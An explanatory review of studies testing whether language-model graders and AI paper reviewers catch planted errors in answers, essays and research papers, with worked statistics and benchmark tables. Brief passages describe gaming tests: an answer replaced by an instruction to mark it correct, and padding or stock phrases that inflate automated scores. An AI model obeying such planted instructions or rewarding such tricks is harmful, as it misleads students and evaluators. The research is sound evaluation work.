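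Nonsense sentences can keep the grammar and connectives of a text while removing all its meaning. If a grader still gives full marks, it can't be relying on what the text says. A lower mark doesn't show that the grader reads carefully, because a sentence like "lamps forgive gravel" is easy to recognize as nonsense.

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of nonsense in question answering in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*. A model answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with nearly the same sequence of parts of speech. But both questions contain the word "Paris", so the model may have relied on that word's association with "France". A test of graders should replace the names as well as the other words.

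Shaib and colleagues also trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on sentences in which each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. When they replaced key words with antonyms, the models still gave the original answer 90% to 93% of the time, even though the meaning had changed. When they put random words in the same grammatical slots, which produced gibberish, the rate fell to between 13% and 24%. If graders behave similarly, passing a nonsense test is weak evidence that they would catch a reversed result.

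### The separation index

Dycke and Gurevych needed a single number to rank AI reviewers, and the same formula works for any grader that returns scores. For each edited copy, the tester subtracts the original's score from the copy's score. Then:

separation index = |mean change after substantive edits − mean change after cosmetic edits| / standard deviation of the changes after cosmetic edits

Dycke and Gurevych call this z, but it is unrelated to the function z in the formula for d′. The standard deviation measures how much the effect of a cosmetic edit varies from one copy to another. Dividing by it makes graders with different scales comparable. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) notes that some metrics use only a narrow range of scores, so all their changes are small. A fall of half a point means more from a grader that gives nearly everything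 a 6 or a 7 than from one that uses the whole scale.

Here are three invented graders:

| | Mean change, substantive edits | Mean change, cosmetic edits | Standard deviation, cosmetic edits | Separation index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader C | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Grader D | −1.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 1.3 / 0.5 = 2.6 |
| Grader E | −0.7 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 1.3 / 0.5 = 2.6 |

Grader C hardly distinguishes errors from rewording. If each grader's score changes are normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of edit, a randomly chosen substantive edit lowers grader C's score more than a randomly chosen cosmetic edit only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For grader D, the figure is 97%.

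Grader E has the same index as grader D but deducts much more for rewording than for errors. The formula takes the absolute difference, so the index doesn't distinguish them, and a tester should always report the two means alongside it. The index is also unreliable for a grader whose marks barely change after cosmetic edits. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a difference of 0.1 points gives an index of 5, although nobody using the marks would notice the difference. With a standard deviation of zero, the index is undefined.

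The index also doesn't show whether a difference could be due to chance. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 for both kinds of edit and the edits are independent. With 100 edits of each kind, grader C's difference of 0.1 is only 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. With 400 of each kind, it is 2.8 times its standard error and probably real, though the index is still 0.2. Dycke and Gurevych use a separate significance test that accounts for several edited copies coming from the same paper.

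For written reviews, the index is the average of three values, calculated from the overall score, the share of positive statements, and how many aspects of the paper's reasoning the review discusses. This average can hide a reaction that appears in only one measure. A reviewer with an index of 0.9 for its score and zero for the other two would average 0.3.

### Making the comparison fair

The index is meaningful only if the two sets of edits differ in their effect on meaning and in little else. The simplest thing to match is the amount of changed text. In Dycke and Gurevych's test, damaged copies contained 2.6 edits on average and cosmetic copies contained 5.8. Their average edit distances, which count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, were closer, at 579 and 771. Because the cosmetic copies changed more on both measures, a grader that reacted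 only to the amount of change would not look like one that had detected the errors.

Fluency is harder to match. If substantive edits leave clumsy sentences, a grader may lower the score for the clumsiness. Three researchers checked a sample of Dycke and Gurevych's substantive edits and judged 91% to be plausible and 90% to damage the paper's soundness, but only 79% to be minimal, meaning they changed no more than necessary. The cosmetic edits included changes between active and passive voice, American and British spelling, small language mistakes and altered layout. Only the language mistakes clearly make the prose worse, so it helps to report results for each kind of cosmetic edit as well as the average.

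The choice of editor can also affect the result. Dycke and Gurevych used GPT-4o-mini for the substantive edits and a different model, Phi-4, for the cosmetic ones. A grader that preferred one model's style could then seem to be reacting to meaning. This probably mattered little here, because they found no significant difference between the two kinds of edit, but it would cast doubt on a positive result. Using the same editor for both sets avoids the problem.

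Harmless edits need checking as well. Doddapaneni and colleagues had people inspect every planted error and classify it as valid, invalid or harmless. Those judged harmless went into the cosmetic set with the paraphrases, for a total of 516.

Repeated runs on unchanged text show how much of the spread in scores is noise. Suppose score changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 after cosmetic edits and 0.4 between two runs on an unchanged document. The variances are then 0.25 and 0.16, so noise accounts for 64% of the variance after cosmetic edits. Averaging four runs of every version would cut the noise variance to 0.04 and the overall standard deviation to about 0.36. Grader D's index would then rise from 2.6 to 3.6 without any change in the grader, so indices from different studies are comparable only if the studies averaged the same number of runs.

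Finally, a grader may seem not to react because the test fails to detect its reaction. Dycke and Gurevych checked for this with an artificial reviewer that was certain to react. It paraphrased an AI review of the original paper for each edited copy. For the damaged copies, it also added a comment about the planted flaw and lowered the score by a random amount. Its separation index was 1.70, compared with 0.13 for the best real AI reviewer, so the test can detect a reaction when there is one.

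But the artificial reviewer responds to every planted flaw, so its sensitivity is easy to detect. The test might not distinguish a grader that notices one flaw in ten from one that notices none. A tester could find the lowest sensitivity the test can detect by making the artificial reviewer respond to fewer and fewer flaws until the test misses it.

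## Do graders mark down answers and essays whose content has been damaged?

Language-model graders usually mark down severe damage, such as an answer to a different question, but they often take nothing off for a single wrong fact in an otherwise good answer. Researchers have tested this much more thoroughly on chatbot answers than on student essays. The most detailed experiment dates from 2024, so its graders are several generations old.

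### The FBI study

Doddapaneni and colleagues built a benchmark called FBI (finding blind spots with an interpretable checklist). GPT-4-Turbo first answered 500 prompts of four kinds, which were long-form writing, factual questions, tasks with explicit instructions, and reasoning problems. It then damaged its own answers in 22 ways. A factual answer might give 1887 instead of 1987, or London instead of Poland. A reasoning answer might state that 2 + 3 = 6, or use 2πr instead of πr². Answers to explicit instructions skipped part of the task or ignored the required format, and long-form answers contained misspellings, jumbled chronology or irrelevant passages. Seventeen graduate students checked the edits. The final set had 2,400 edited answers, of which 1,884 were damaged and 516 had harmless edits.

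The five graders were GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Prometheus 2, an open model trained specially for grading. GPT-4-Turbo got the fullest test. The first three rows below show how often an edit failed to lower its score, and the last row shows how often the edited answer got full marks:

| How GPT-4-Turbo graded | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless edits |
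|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 73% | 67% | 71% | 22% | 83% |
| Score with explanation | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| Score with explanation and rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% | 96% |
| Score with reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |

A good grader has low figures in the four columns for damaged answers and a high figure for harmless edits. Without a reference answer, GPT-4-Turbo missed more than half of the damaged answers in every column except reasoning.

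The averages hide big differences between types of error. When GPT-4-Turbo gave a score with an explanation and no rubric, it marked down 82 of 91 incoherent answers but only 18 of 71 with events or steps in the wrong order, and 12 of 81 that made a false assumption about the task. Within the reasoning problems, it missed 23% of the calculation errors and 44% of the errors in which only the final answer was wrong. A reader can find a wrong final answer by comparing it with the line above, so the 44% miss rate is poor for a grader supposedly following the argument. Perhaps GPT-4-Turbo gave credit for the method, but a wrong final answer should still lower the score.

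GPT-4-Turbo also compared each damaged answer with its original, in both orders. Under the basic comparison prompt, it never preferred the damaged version of a factual answer in both orders, but its verdict changed with the order in 172 of 472 comparisons. Doddapaneni and colleagues count these changed verdicts as misses, although an unstable verdict isn't the same as judging the two answers equal.

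When the damage consisted of false assumptions, GPT-4-Turbo, given detailed rules and a named quality to judge, preferred the damaged answer in 65 of the 81 pairs, whichever answer came first. The invented details about the task may have made the damaged answers look more thorough, in which case the grader was rewarding the defect.

### A blind grader or a reluctant one?

GPT-4-Turbo missed 73% of the factual damage with the rubric and 54% without it, so the rubric seems to have made it worse at detecting such damage. With the rubric, it also ignored 96% of the harmless edits, up from 71%. A grader that rarely changes its judgment would produce both results.

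The formula for d′ can show whether the rubric did anything else. If we treat a lowered score as a flag, the rubric prompt flagged 27% of the factually damaged answers and 4% of the harmless ones, so d′ = z(0.27) − z(0.04) = −0.61 + 1.75 = 1.14. Without the rubric, d′ = z(0.46) − z(0.29) = −0.10 + 0.55 = 0.45. For the prompt with a reference answer, we can treat anything below full marks as a flag. The same calculation then gives:

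| d′ for GPT-4-Turbo | Long-form | Factual | Instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with explanation | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 1.23 |
| Score with explanation and rubric | 0.71 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 2.19 |
| Score with reference answer | 0.98 | 1.56 | 0.36 | 2.08 |

With the rubric, GPT-4-Turbo lowered scores much less often, but its deductions were better evidence of a defect. Suppose half of a set of factual answers contain a planted error and the other half contain only harmless edits. With the rubric, 87% of the answers marked down would be damaged ones. Without it, the figure would be 61%, because the grader also marked down so many paraphrases. The prompt without the rubric is still better for catching as many errors as possible.

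These values of d′ are rough. The study gives only one figure per prompt for harmless edits, so the calculation uses the same false-alarm rate for all four kinds of answer. With the rubric, that rate is based on about 20 answers. Still, d′ is higher with the rubric in every column, so it's hard to argue that the rubric simply made the grader less able to detect damage.

The scale is one likely reason for the reluctance. The rubric prompts used marks from 1 to 3, while the plain prompt, taken from Zheng and colleagues, used 1 to 10. A good answer with one wrong date might deserve an 8 instead of a 9. On a three-point scale, the grader must give it either the top mark or the middle one, and the top mark is often more reasonable. When Doddapaneni and colleagues widened the scale to five points, detection improved slightly. Coarse marks therefore explain some of the misses, but the experiment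 doesn't show how many, since five marks are still fairly few.

The reference answer helped most with factual answers. Part of the improvement in the raw figures came from harsher grading, however, because GPT-4-Turbo also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless edits. For tasks with explicit instructions, it withheld full marks from 51% of the damaged answers, only 14 percentage points more, so most of those deductions probably had nothing to do with the planted error.

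### Errors in the explanation but not in the score

GPT-4-Turbo sometimes wrote that an answer contained a mistake but deducted nothing for it. To count these cases, Doddapaneni and colleagues collected its explanations for damaged answers whose scores had not fallen, and asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether each one reported any error. With the plain prompt, 140 of 904 explanations did. The share was highest for reasoning problems, at 47 of 124, and lowest for factual answers, at 21 of 260.

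Another prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to judge a single quality, which for factual questions was whether the answer contained made-up content. With this prompt, it lowered the score of only 127 of the 483 factually damaged answers, compared with 220 under the plain prompt, but it mentioned an error in its explanations for another 111. Counting both the errors it penalised and those it only mentioned, the totals are 241 for the plain prompt and 238 for this one. GPT-4-Turbo seems to have noticed about as many errors with either prompt, and the main difference was how often it took marks off for them.

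The totals may be too high, because GPT-3.5-Turbo checked for any reported mistake, not specifically the planted one. Still, from the scores alone, the second prompt would have seemed to make GPT-4-Turbo much worse at finding false facts. Even counting the explanations, about half of the factual errors were not mentioned and did not lower the score.

The other graders did worse on factual answers. With the plain prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 73% of the damage and Claude 3 Opus missed 84%. Llama's published percentages can't be right, since some exceed 100%, but the underlying counts give a miss rate of about 87%. Prometheus 2, which also saw a reference answer, gave full marks to 62% of the factually damaged answers but only 38% of the answers with harmless edits. The two sets contain different mixtures of prompts, so this doesn't prove that it preferred errors, but its marks clearly didn't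 help to find them.

### Newer graders

A new model may do better on all of this, but the later tests are smaller or narrower than FBI, and none of them repeats it with the same answers.

*ReFACT* (2025) is a benchmark of scientific answers that contain plausible falsehoods. In its comparison task, GPT-4o was right only 60% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. In a separate test of locating the false passage, Llama-3.3-70B did much better when the error was a negation (0.69 and 0.61 on two measures) than when it was a changed entity, such as a name or a substance (0.13 and 0.24). A wrong name may contradict nothing in the surrounding text, so the model has to recall the correct one to find the error.

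*FBI* shows no such gap in scores. With the plain prompt, GPT-4-Turbo missed 46% of reversed facts and 51% of swapped names. However, a grader can lower a score without locating the error, which the *ReFACT* task requires it to do.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) planted increasing numbers of factual errors in the long answers to 100 questions that people had typed into Google, and measured how consistently each grading method's scores fell as errors were added. Scores from asking a language model for a verdict tracked the errors less reliably than scores from more explicit methods. One alternative used a language model only to split the answer into sentences, then checked them with a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. It was also cheaper, although it wasn't always the most reliable.

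Dev and colleagues used their Judge Reliability Harness on four more recent graders: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. In what they call a label flip, GPT-4o mini rewrote a response so that it clearly broke the rubric or deserved the opposite verdict, while keeping its topic and overall structure. The responses came from two safety benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, in which the grader mostly has to decide yes or no. Unaltered copies of the responses show how often the graders were right anyway:

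| Average over four graders | Unaltered copies | After a label flip |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS | 83% | 50% |
| HarmBench | 68% | 63% |

Reversing the meaning reduced the graders' accuracy to chance on FORTRESS. It made little difference on HarmBench, but only because the graders were already wrong about a third of the time.

These samples are very small. On FORTRESS, individual graders judged between three and seven of the ten flipped responses correctly, and a score of five out of ten is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 19% to 81%. Gemini 3 Pro and a human reviewer accepted the rewritten responses, but some may have been only mildly harmful if GPT-4o mini, which edited them, was reluctant to write anything worse.

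The same study gives that worry some basis. Dev and colleagues also edited 16 transcripts of AI agents doing multi-step tasks, this time using GPT-4o, so that the agent's behaviour broke the rubric. The model's safety training interfered with the edits, and people had to correct 14 of the 16. After the corrections, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, caught 11. On another 16 transcripts edited to satisfy the rubric, Gemini raised four false alarms and each of the others raised one. So graders can find damage in a long transcript, at least if the rubric defines a violation and human reviewers have confirmed that the transcript contains one.

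### Damage that the rubric does not mention

In the most demanding recent test, *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted one error at a time in answers to medical questions, then graded the original and altered answers with the same rubric. The rubrics came from three benchmarks, HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Each rubric lists criteria that a response should or shouldn't meet, and the grader checks each criterion separately.

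OpenAI's o3 model wrote the original answers, and another model planted 13 types of error in them, including wrong doses, wrong numerical thresholds, mistaken diagnoses and advice to wait when the patient needs urgent care. A program checked that the rest of each answer had stayed the same, and a language model checked that the error was present, read fluently and could affect treatment. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80% of these reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

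The commonest result on all three benchmarks was a tie. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results with a paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

An AUROC of 1 means that the original always outscores the damaged version, and 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the two. HealthBench had the highest AUROC, 0.599, so the original's win rate was about 20 percentage points higher than the damaged version's (2 × 0.599 − 1 ≈ 0.20). HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. It has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench, so a planted error is less likely to affect any of them.

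The HealthBench rubrics favoured the original in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics detected least well, although the clinicians agreed that these could change treatment. The rubrics can miss such errors because an answer that recommends a hundredfold overdose of paracetamol still satisfies a criterion that only requires it to recommend paracetamol.

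A tie therefore doesn't show whether the grader missed the error. The grader may have detected it but had no criterion that allowed it to take off marks. A doctor who had to apply the same criteria one by one, with no room for other objections, would often produce a tie too.

Other results from the study indicate that the graders are partly responsible, not just the marking scheme. General criteria, such as whether the advice is accurate, did worse than criteria written for the particular question, with an AUROC of 0.54 against 0.61. An attentive grader should do well with general criteria, because they allow it to object to any error. Newer models had the same problem. When Farrow and colleagues regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result for both.

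A detailed rubric helps in the same way as a reference answer, by supplying the facts. One experiment used a separate set of 490 pairs, each with a correct and a false answer to a medical question. The most detailed rubrics drew on information about the right answer, and 79% of their criteria concerned specific facts. On the hardest pairs, graders using these rubrics reached an AUROC of 0.792. Without the fact-checking criteria, the AUROC fell to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The choice of grader also mattered less with detailed rubrics than with a generic one.

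One remedy is to give the grader an explicit criterion for each type of error. With these criteria, the grader caught 91% of the fabricated evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments in a subset of HealthBench. But it also flagged real studies as fabricated, especially those published after its training data ended.

Searching for evidence seems more promising for catching errors that nobody anticipated. Farrow and colleagues took 380 pairs with tied scores, split the answers into claims and searched for evidence on each. The search flagged the planted error in about 78% of the pairs, but it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers one claim per pair and the second covers any claim in an answer. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of the flags on them may be correct. Still, a method that flags more than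 half of ordinary answers would need a good deal of human checking.

### Short answers by students

Engines for scoring student writing are much older than language models, and some of them rewarded padding. Walsh and Ivan (2026) review this history in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*. Early engines gave higher scores when an essay repeated sentences or paragraphs, and stock phrases such as "on the other hand" had outsized effects. A more recent engine, built on a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), still added an average of 0.93 points on a scale of 1 to 6 when a response contained the same text twice.

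Walsh and Ivan tried similar tricks on a system based on GPT-5 models that scores short written responses to everyday dilemmas, such as a quarrel between two students who lead a group project. A language model identifies signs of skills like collaboration, and a statistical formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. Duplicating the text of 545 responses lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82. Restating the scenario at the end made responses 77% longer but did not change the average. Adding a stock sentence that promised a respectful, non-judgmental approach raised the average to 3.28, a small gain, though the sentence arguably adds some content.

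They also shuffled the responses among the questions, so that every response was still a genuine piece of student writing but answered the wrong question. This is a severe form of damage that leaves the wording of each response untouched, so a grader that looked only at the writing would give the same scores as before. The scores fell sharply:

| Which question the response was paired with | Average score | Share with the lowest score |
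|---|---|---|
| The right one | 3.11 | 3.7% |
| A different one testing the same skill | 2.38 | 13.2% |
| A different one testing another skill | 1.69 | 35.0% |

The system clearly responds to content, but a response to the wrong question about the same skill kept about 65% of the points it had earned above the minimum of 1. Walsh and Ivan expected the difference between the two kinds of mismatch, because the system looks for the same features in answers to every question about a skill. Using the same features also means that a student who writes convincingly about collaboration can earn marks without addressing the situation described in the question. Both researchers work for the company that runs the test, and they tested only this system. Since a formula sets the final score, a language model that awards marks directly could behave differently.

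Weaker models had more trouble with mismatches. In a similar check, described in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (2025), the organisers of a shared task kept each answer but replaced its question with another, usually about the same document. The average rating fell from 66 to 26 with GPT-4.1-nano and from 83 to 59 with Gemma-3-27b, but only from 62 to 58 with Mistral-7b. Gemma's ratings of the mismatched pairs had a standard deviation of 43, so it probably still rated many of them highly. Gemma responded more clearly when the organisers altered the answers themselves, by shuffling the words or substituting unrelated material. Its average dropped to 33, though shuffled words are about the easiest damage to notice.

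Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, replaced students' entire short answers to science questions with a fixed text, such as "I don't know", the single word "solution", or an instruction to mark the answer correct. They also gave the grader, Qwen 2.5-72B, the question, a reference answer and the grading guidelines. The grader rejected more than 90% of the replacement answers.

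In the remaining cases, when the student's answer was only the word "solution", the grader sometimes reconstructed a correct justification from the reference answer and credited the student with it. A reference answer normally helps a grader notice errors, but here it supplied the content that the student's answer lacked. If this also happens with real answers that are vague or half finished, students will get marks for things they never wrote.

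Deng and colleagues report that the grader often classified irrelevant answers as partially correct. These were unaltered student answers that human markers had labelled irrelevant, so the result measures agreement with human labels, not detection of planted defects. It fits the same pattern of generous grading, although some of the labels may be debatable.

Their word-level edits show how easily a tester can damage an answer by accident. They replaced words with synonyms, expecting the grade to stay the same, but this reduced the grader's accuracy more than typing errors, scanning errors or inserted words did. They examined two of the correct answers that the grader then rejected and found that the substitutions could change the meaning or break the grammar. In a science answer, the nearest synonym of a technical term is often a different concept. At least some of the grader's apparent oversensitivity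 to wording was therefore a justified reaction to changed content.

### Essays

The question is harder to test with essays because a marker may reasonably give an essay the same grade despite a small error, such as a wrong date. To show that a grader follows an essay's argument, a tester would have to break something the argument depends on, such as the link between the evidence and the conclusion.

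The available experiments mostly change an essay's language rather than damage its content. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) used language models to alter essays in three ways, by correcting the writer's mistakes, simplifying the language or making it more complex. It measured the changes with seven indicators, including vocabulary, sentence structure and the density of errors, and compared each essay's meaning before and after to check that the content was preserved. This design is a good test of whether a grader responds to the language skills in its rubric, but it can't show whether the grader would notice damaged content.

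Dev and colleagues also kept the meaning of their essays unchanged, but their results show how much noise a test of damaged essays would have to overcome. The graders marked ten essays on a scale of 1 to 6. On unaltered copies, they gave the expected mark only 38% of the time on average, and their average error ranged from 0.4 marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. On paraphrased copies, they gave the expected mark 60% of the time. Paraphrasing is unlikely to make an essay easier to grade, so the difference probably comes mostly from the small sample.

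Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disrupt grading more than wording changes do. The essays support this only weakly, because extra spaces and blank lines gave results of 35% to 53%, about the same as no change. With only ten essays, the same noise would hide the one-mark drop, out of six, that a broken argument should cause.

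## How many planted errors do AI reviewers find in full research papers?

Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, ran an early version of this test on 13 very short computer science papers that they wrote themselves. Each paper described a problem and some claimed results, and contained one planted error, either a mathematical mistake or a false conclusion from data. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors. Eight other models, including Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMa, found none.

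The count of seven papers is generous, because GPT-4 had nine chances at each paper (three responses to each of three prompts) and needed to succeed only once. Of the 117 responses, 45 (38%) found the error. GPT-4 succeeded in 13 of 39 responses when it was given the whole text and asked directly to check it, and in 19 of 39 when it received a few sentences at a time and checked them against the earlier ones. In the six papers where it never succeeded, the text did not include a full proof of the false claim, so GPT-4 would have needed outside knowledge to see the problem.

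A planted error in a full-length paper may be a single symbol among tens of thousands of words. The best detection rates range from 39% to about 80%, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests.

### Errors that a model had already missed

The 39% comes from FLAWS, a benchmark by Xi and colleagues. It contains 713 pairs, each consisting of a machine-learning paper and an error planted in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 wrote the errors. Each model then discarded those it judged too easy or could find itself, which left 39% of Gemini's 4,025 errors and 7% of GPT-5's 9,154.

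Five models then read the damaged papers as PDFs and listed up to ten suspicious excerpts, with the most serious first:

| Model | Error among the first three excerpts | Error among all ten | Average number of excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

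GPT-5 found twice as many errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro when the models could return up to ten excerpts, but only about a fifth more when they could return up to three. Much of its lead therefore comes from returning a longer list, although a longer list may also reflect a more thorough check of the paper.

Neither invalid planted errors nor inaccurate matching can explain the low detection rates. Machine-learning researchers checked 58 of the planted errors and accepted 57. They also checked whether models had found the errors, and the automatic matching agreed with them in 246 of the 253 cases where they agreed with each other.

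The filter is a more likely explanation, because it kept only errors that one strong model had already missed. Even so, GPT-5 found 30.9% of the errors that it had written and previously missed. The two attempts differed somewhat, since GPT-5 read the paper's source file the first time and the PDF the second, and the second round of matching was more lenient. But a single miss doesn't prove that a model can't find an error.

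### The same model on easier errors

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 220 papers that three machine-learning conferences had chosen for talks in 2025. Several models each planted 10 to 20 errors per paper in their own copies. The errors ranged from invalid steps in a method to fabricated references and exaggerated claims. Quality control removed failed and implausible edits, but not easy ones, and usually left slightly more than ten errors per paper. GPT-5.1 judged whether a reported problem meant the same as a planted one.

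Ten models searched for the errors in 46 of these papers, reading each paper in one pass. GPT-5 had the highest detection rate, 51.4%, and Kimi K2 the lowest, about 15%. The rate also depended on which model had written the errors. GPT-5 found 72.4% of the errors it had written but only 37.1% of those written by GLM-4.6.

GPT-5 found 72.4% of its own errors in this benchmark and 30.9% in FLAWS. The limit of ten excerpts and other details probably explain some of this gap, but the filter must explain much of it. The gap is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the ten models, so the choice of errors can affect a detection rate more than the choice of model.

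Here too, a larger share of the findings in the longer lists matched no planted error. About 35% of GPT-5's findings matched one, compared with about half of Doubao-Seed-1.6's, though Doubao-Seed-1.6 found only 20% of the planted errors. Some of the unmatched findings may be real faults in the original papers.

Tu and colleagues also varied the number of findings directly, using single sections of papers with about one planted error each:

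| Model | Errors found, one finding allowed | Errors found, no limit | Findings that matched, one allowed | Findings that matched, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.8% | 82.0% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.0% | 75.4% | 53.8% | 27.3% |

Removing the limit raised Claude's detection rate by 36 percentage points, but Claude then produced about four findings that matched no planted error for every one that did. That ratio might be acceptable to an author checking their own draft, but probably not to an editor with hundreds of submissions.

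In the same experiment, training on planted errors raised the detection rate of a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 13.9% to 52.3% when it was allowed one finding, which is higher than the rate for either large model. Qwen3-8B may have learned to read more critically. But the same language models wrote the errors for both training and testing, so it may instead have learned to recognize how they write planted errors. Testing it on errors written by people would help separate these explanations.

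### What a penalty for false alarms changes

In *SciReview*, a benchmark presented at ICML 2026, a human expert in the field plants a few conceptual errors in an expert-written research text and explains why each is wrong. The errors must be plausible in context, and a reader must not be able to find them by simply looking up a fact. *SciReview* sorts the errors into two levels of difficulty based on tests with several leading models.

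GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. Under a stricter rule that disqualified any run with a false alarm, GPT-5.4's score fell to 10%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45%. If a disqualified run scores zero, more than four fifths of GPT-5.4's original score came from runs that contained a false alarm.

The stricter rule is too harsh for most practical purposes, because a review that finds four real errors but makes one mistaken complaint gets a zero, the same as a less useful empty review. Still, the rule reversed the order of the two models, and the field experts also rated Gemini's reviews highest overall. The rankings by Xi and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues don't penalise false alarms, so they may also favour models that flag errors more readily.

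### Reading a paper in one pass or in parts

Nguyen and colleagues compared complete reviewing systems, not just models. They used Gemini 3 Flash to plant 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight fields, including econometrics, genomics and high-energy physics, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the detectability check. Because the strongest models were expensive to run, the main results cover only 24 of the papers, three from each field.

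The simplest system gives a model the whole paper and asks for every problem it can find. The most successful one, OpenAIReview, is an open-source program from the Chicago Human+AI Lab, which works through the paper in order:

1. It splits the paper into passages of roughly equal length.
2. It gives the model one passage at a time, together with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the notation, definitions, key equations, assumptions and claims so far.
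3. The model lists any problems in the passage, and a separate call adds new material to the summary.
4. At the end, the program merges comments about the same problem.

The summary allows the model to notice, for example, that a symbol on page 12 no longer has the meaning that page 3 gave it. Every model found more errors this way:

| Model | One pass | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
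| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 31.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

With OpenAIReview, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the cheaper models, gained 25 percentage points and came close to GPT-5.5's one-pass result, while GPT-5.5 gained 12. But OpenAIReview also makes more comments: on a separate set of weaker conference papers, GPT-5.5 made about 7 per paper in one pass and 22 with OpenAIReview. Nguyen and colleagues consider the extra comments its main advantage. To find out how much the summary contributes, a tester would have to allow both methods the same number of comments.

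Two other systems did worse than most models with a single prompt. Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found 26.5% of the errors. The open-source program "coarse", which splits the work among several agents, found at most 20.7%. Both usually write only 5 to 10 comments per paper, while a damaged copy contained roughly 15 errors, so neither could have come close to finding them all. Their low rates therefore don't show that they choose the wrong problems to mention.

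Biswas and colleagues found a similar benefit from reading in stages. To test their AAAI-26 reviewing system, they built a benchmark called SPECS, named after the five aspects of a paper the system examines. They used a language model to plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. They kept an edit if the original wording matched the source file and the edited paper still compiled, but these checks don't show that a reader could find the error. A judge model then decided whether the full written review explicitly identified the error.

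| Aspect damaged | Single prompt | Full AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system found 500 of the errors and the single prompt found 336. Both were tested on the same errors, so the comparison is fair. But it doesn't show which part of the full system helped, because the stages added code execution and web search as well as repeated reading.

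Tu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of a summary. They had models read papers section by section, with and without a shared summary of the whole document:

| Model | Whole paper at once | Sections, no summary | Sections with summary | Planned tasks for specialist agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.7% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 55.4% | 60.7% | 70.3% |
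| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 45.8% | 48.4% | 57.3% |

Splitting the paper without a summary slightly reduced GPT-5's detection rate, probably because it could no longer compare distant sections. Claude gained 11 points from the split alone and only 3 more from the summary, so it may have had more trouble attending to every part of a long document. Claude's row uses errors written by o4-mini and the other two rows use errors written by GPT-5, so comparisons across a row are safer than comparisons down a column. The 80% figure comes from the last column, but there GPT-5 was looking for errors it had written itself.

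### Which errors do AI reviewers miss?

If AI reviewers relied on surface form, they would most often miss errors that leave a paper looking normal. Nguyen and colleagues planted four classes of error, which makes it possible to check this to some extent. The results are for GPT-5.5:

| Class | Example | One pass | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Reporting only the best of several random runs | 67.0% | 85.2% |
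| False claim | Saying that a higher prediction error is better | 67.0% | 83.3% |
| Faulty reasoning in a proof | Leaving out a case that the proof needs | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Local mathematical edit | Changing ≤ to ≥, or one subscript to another | 45.8% | 47.3% |

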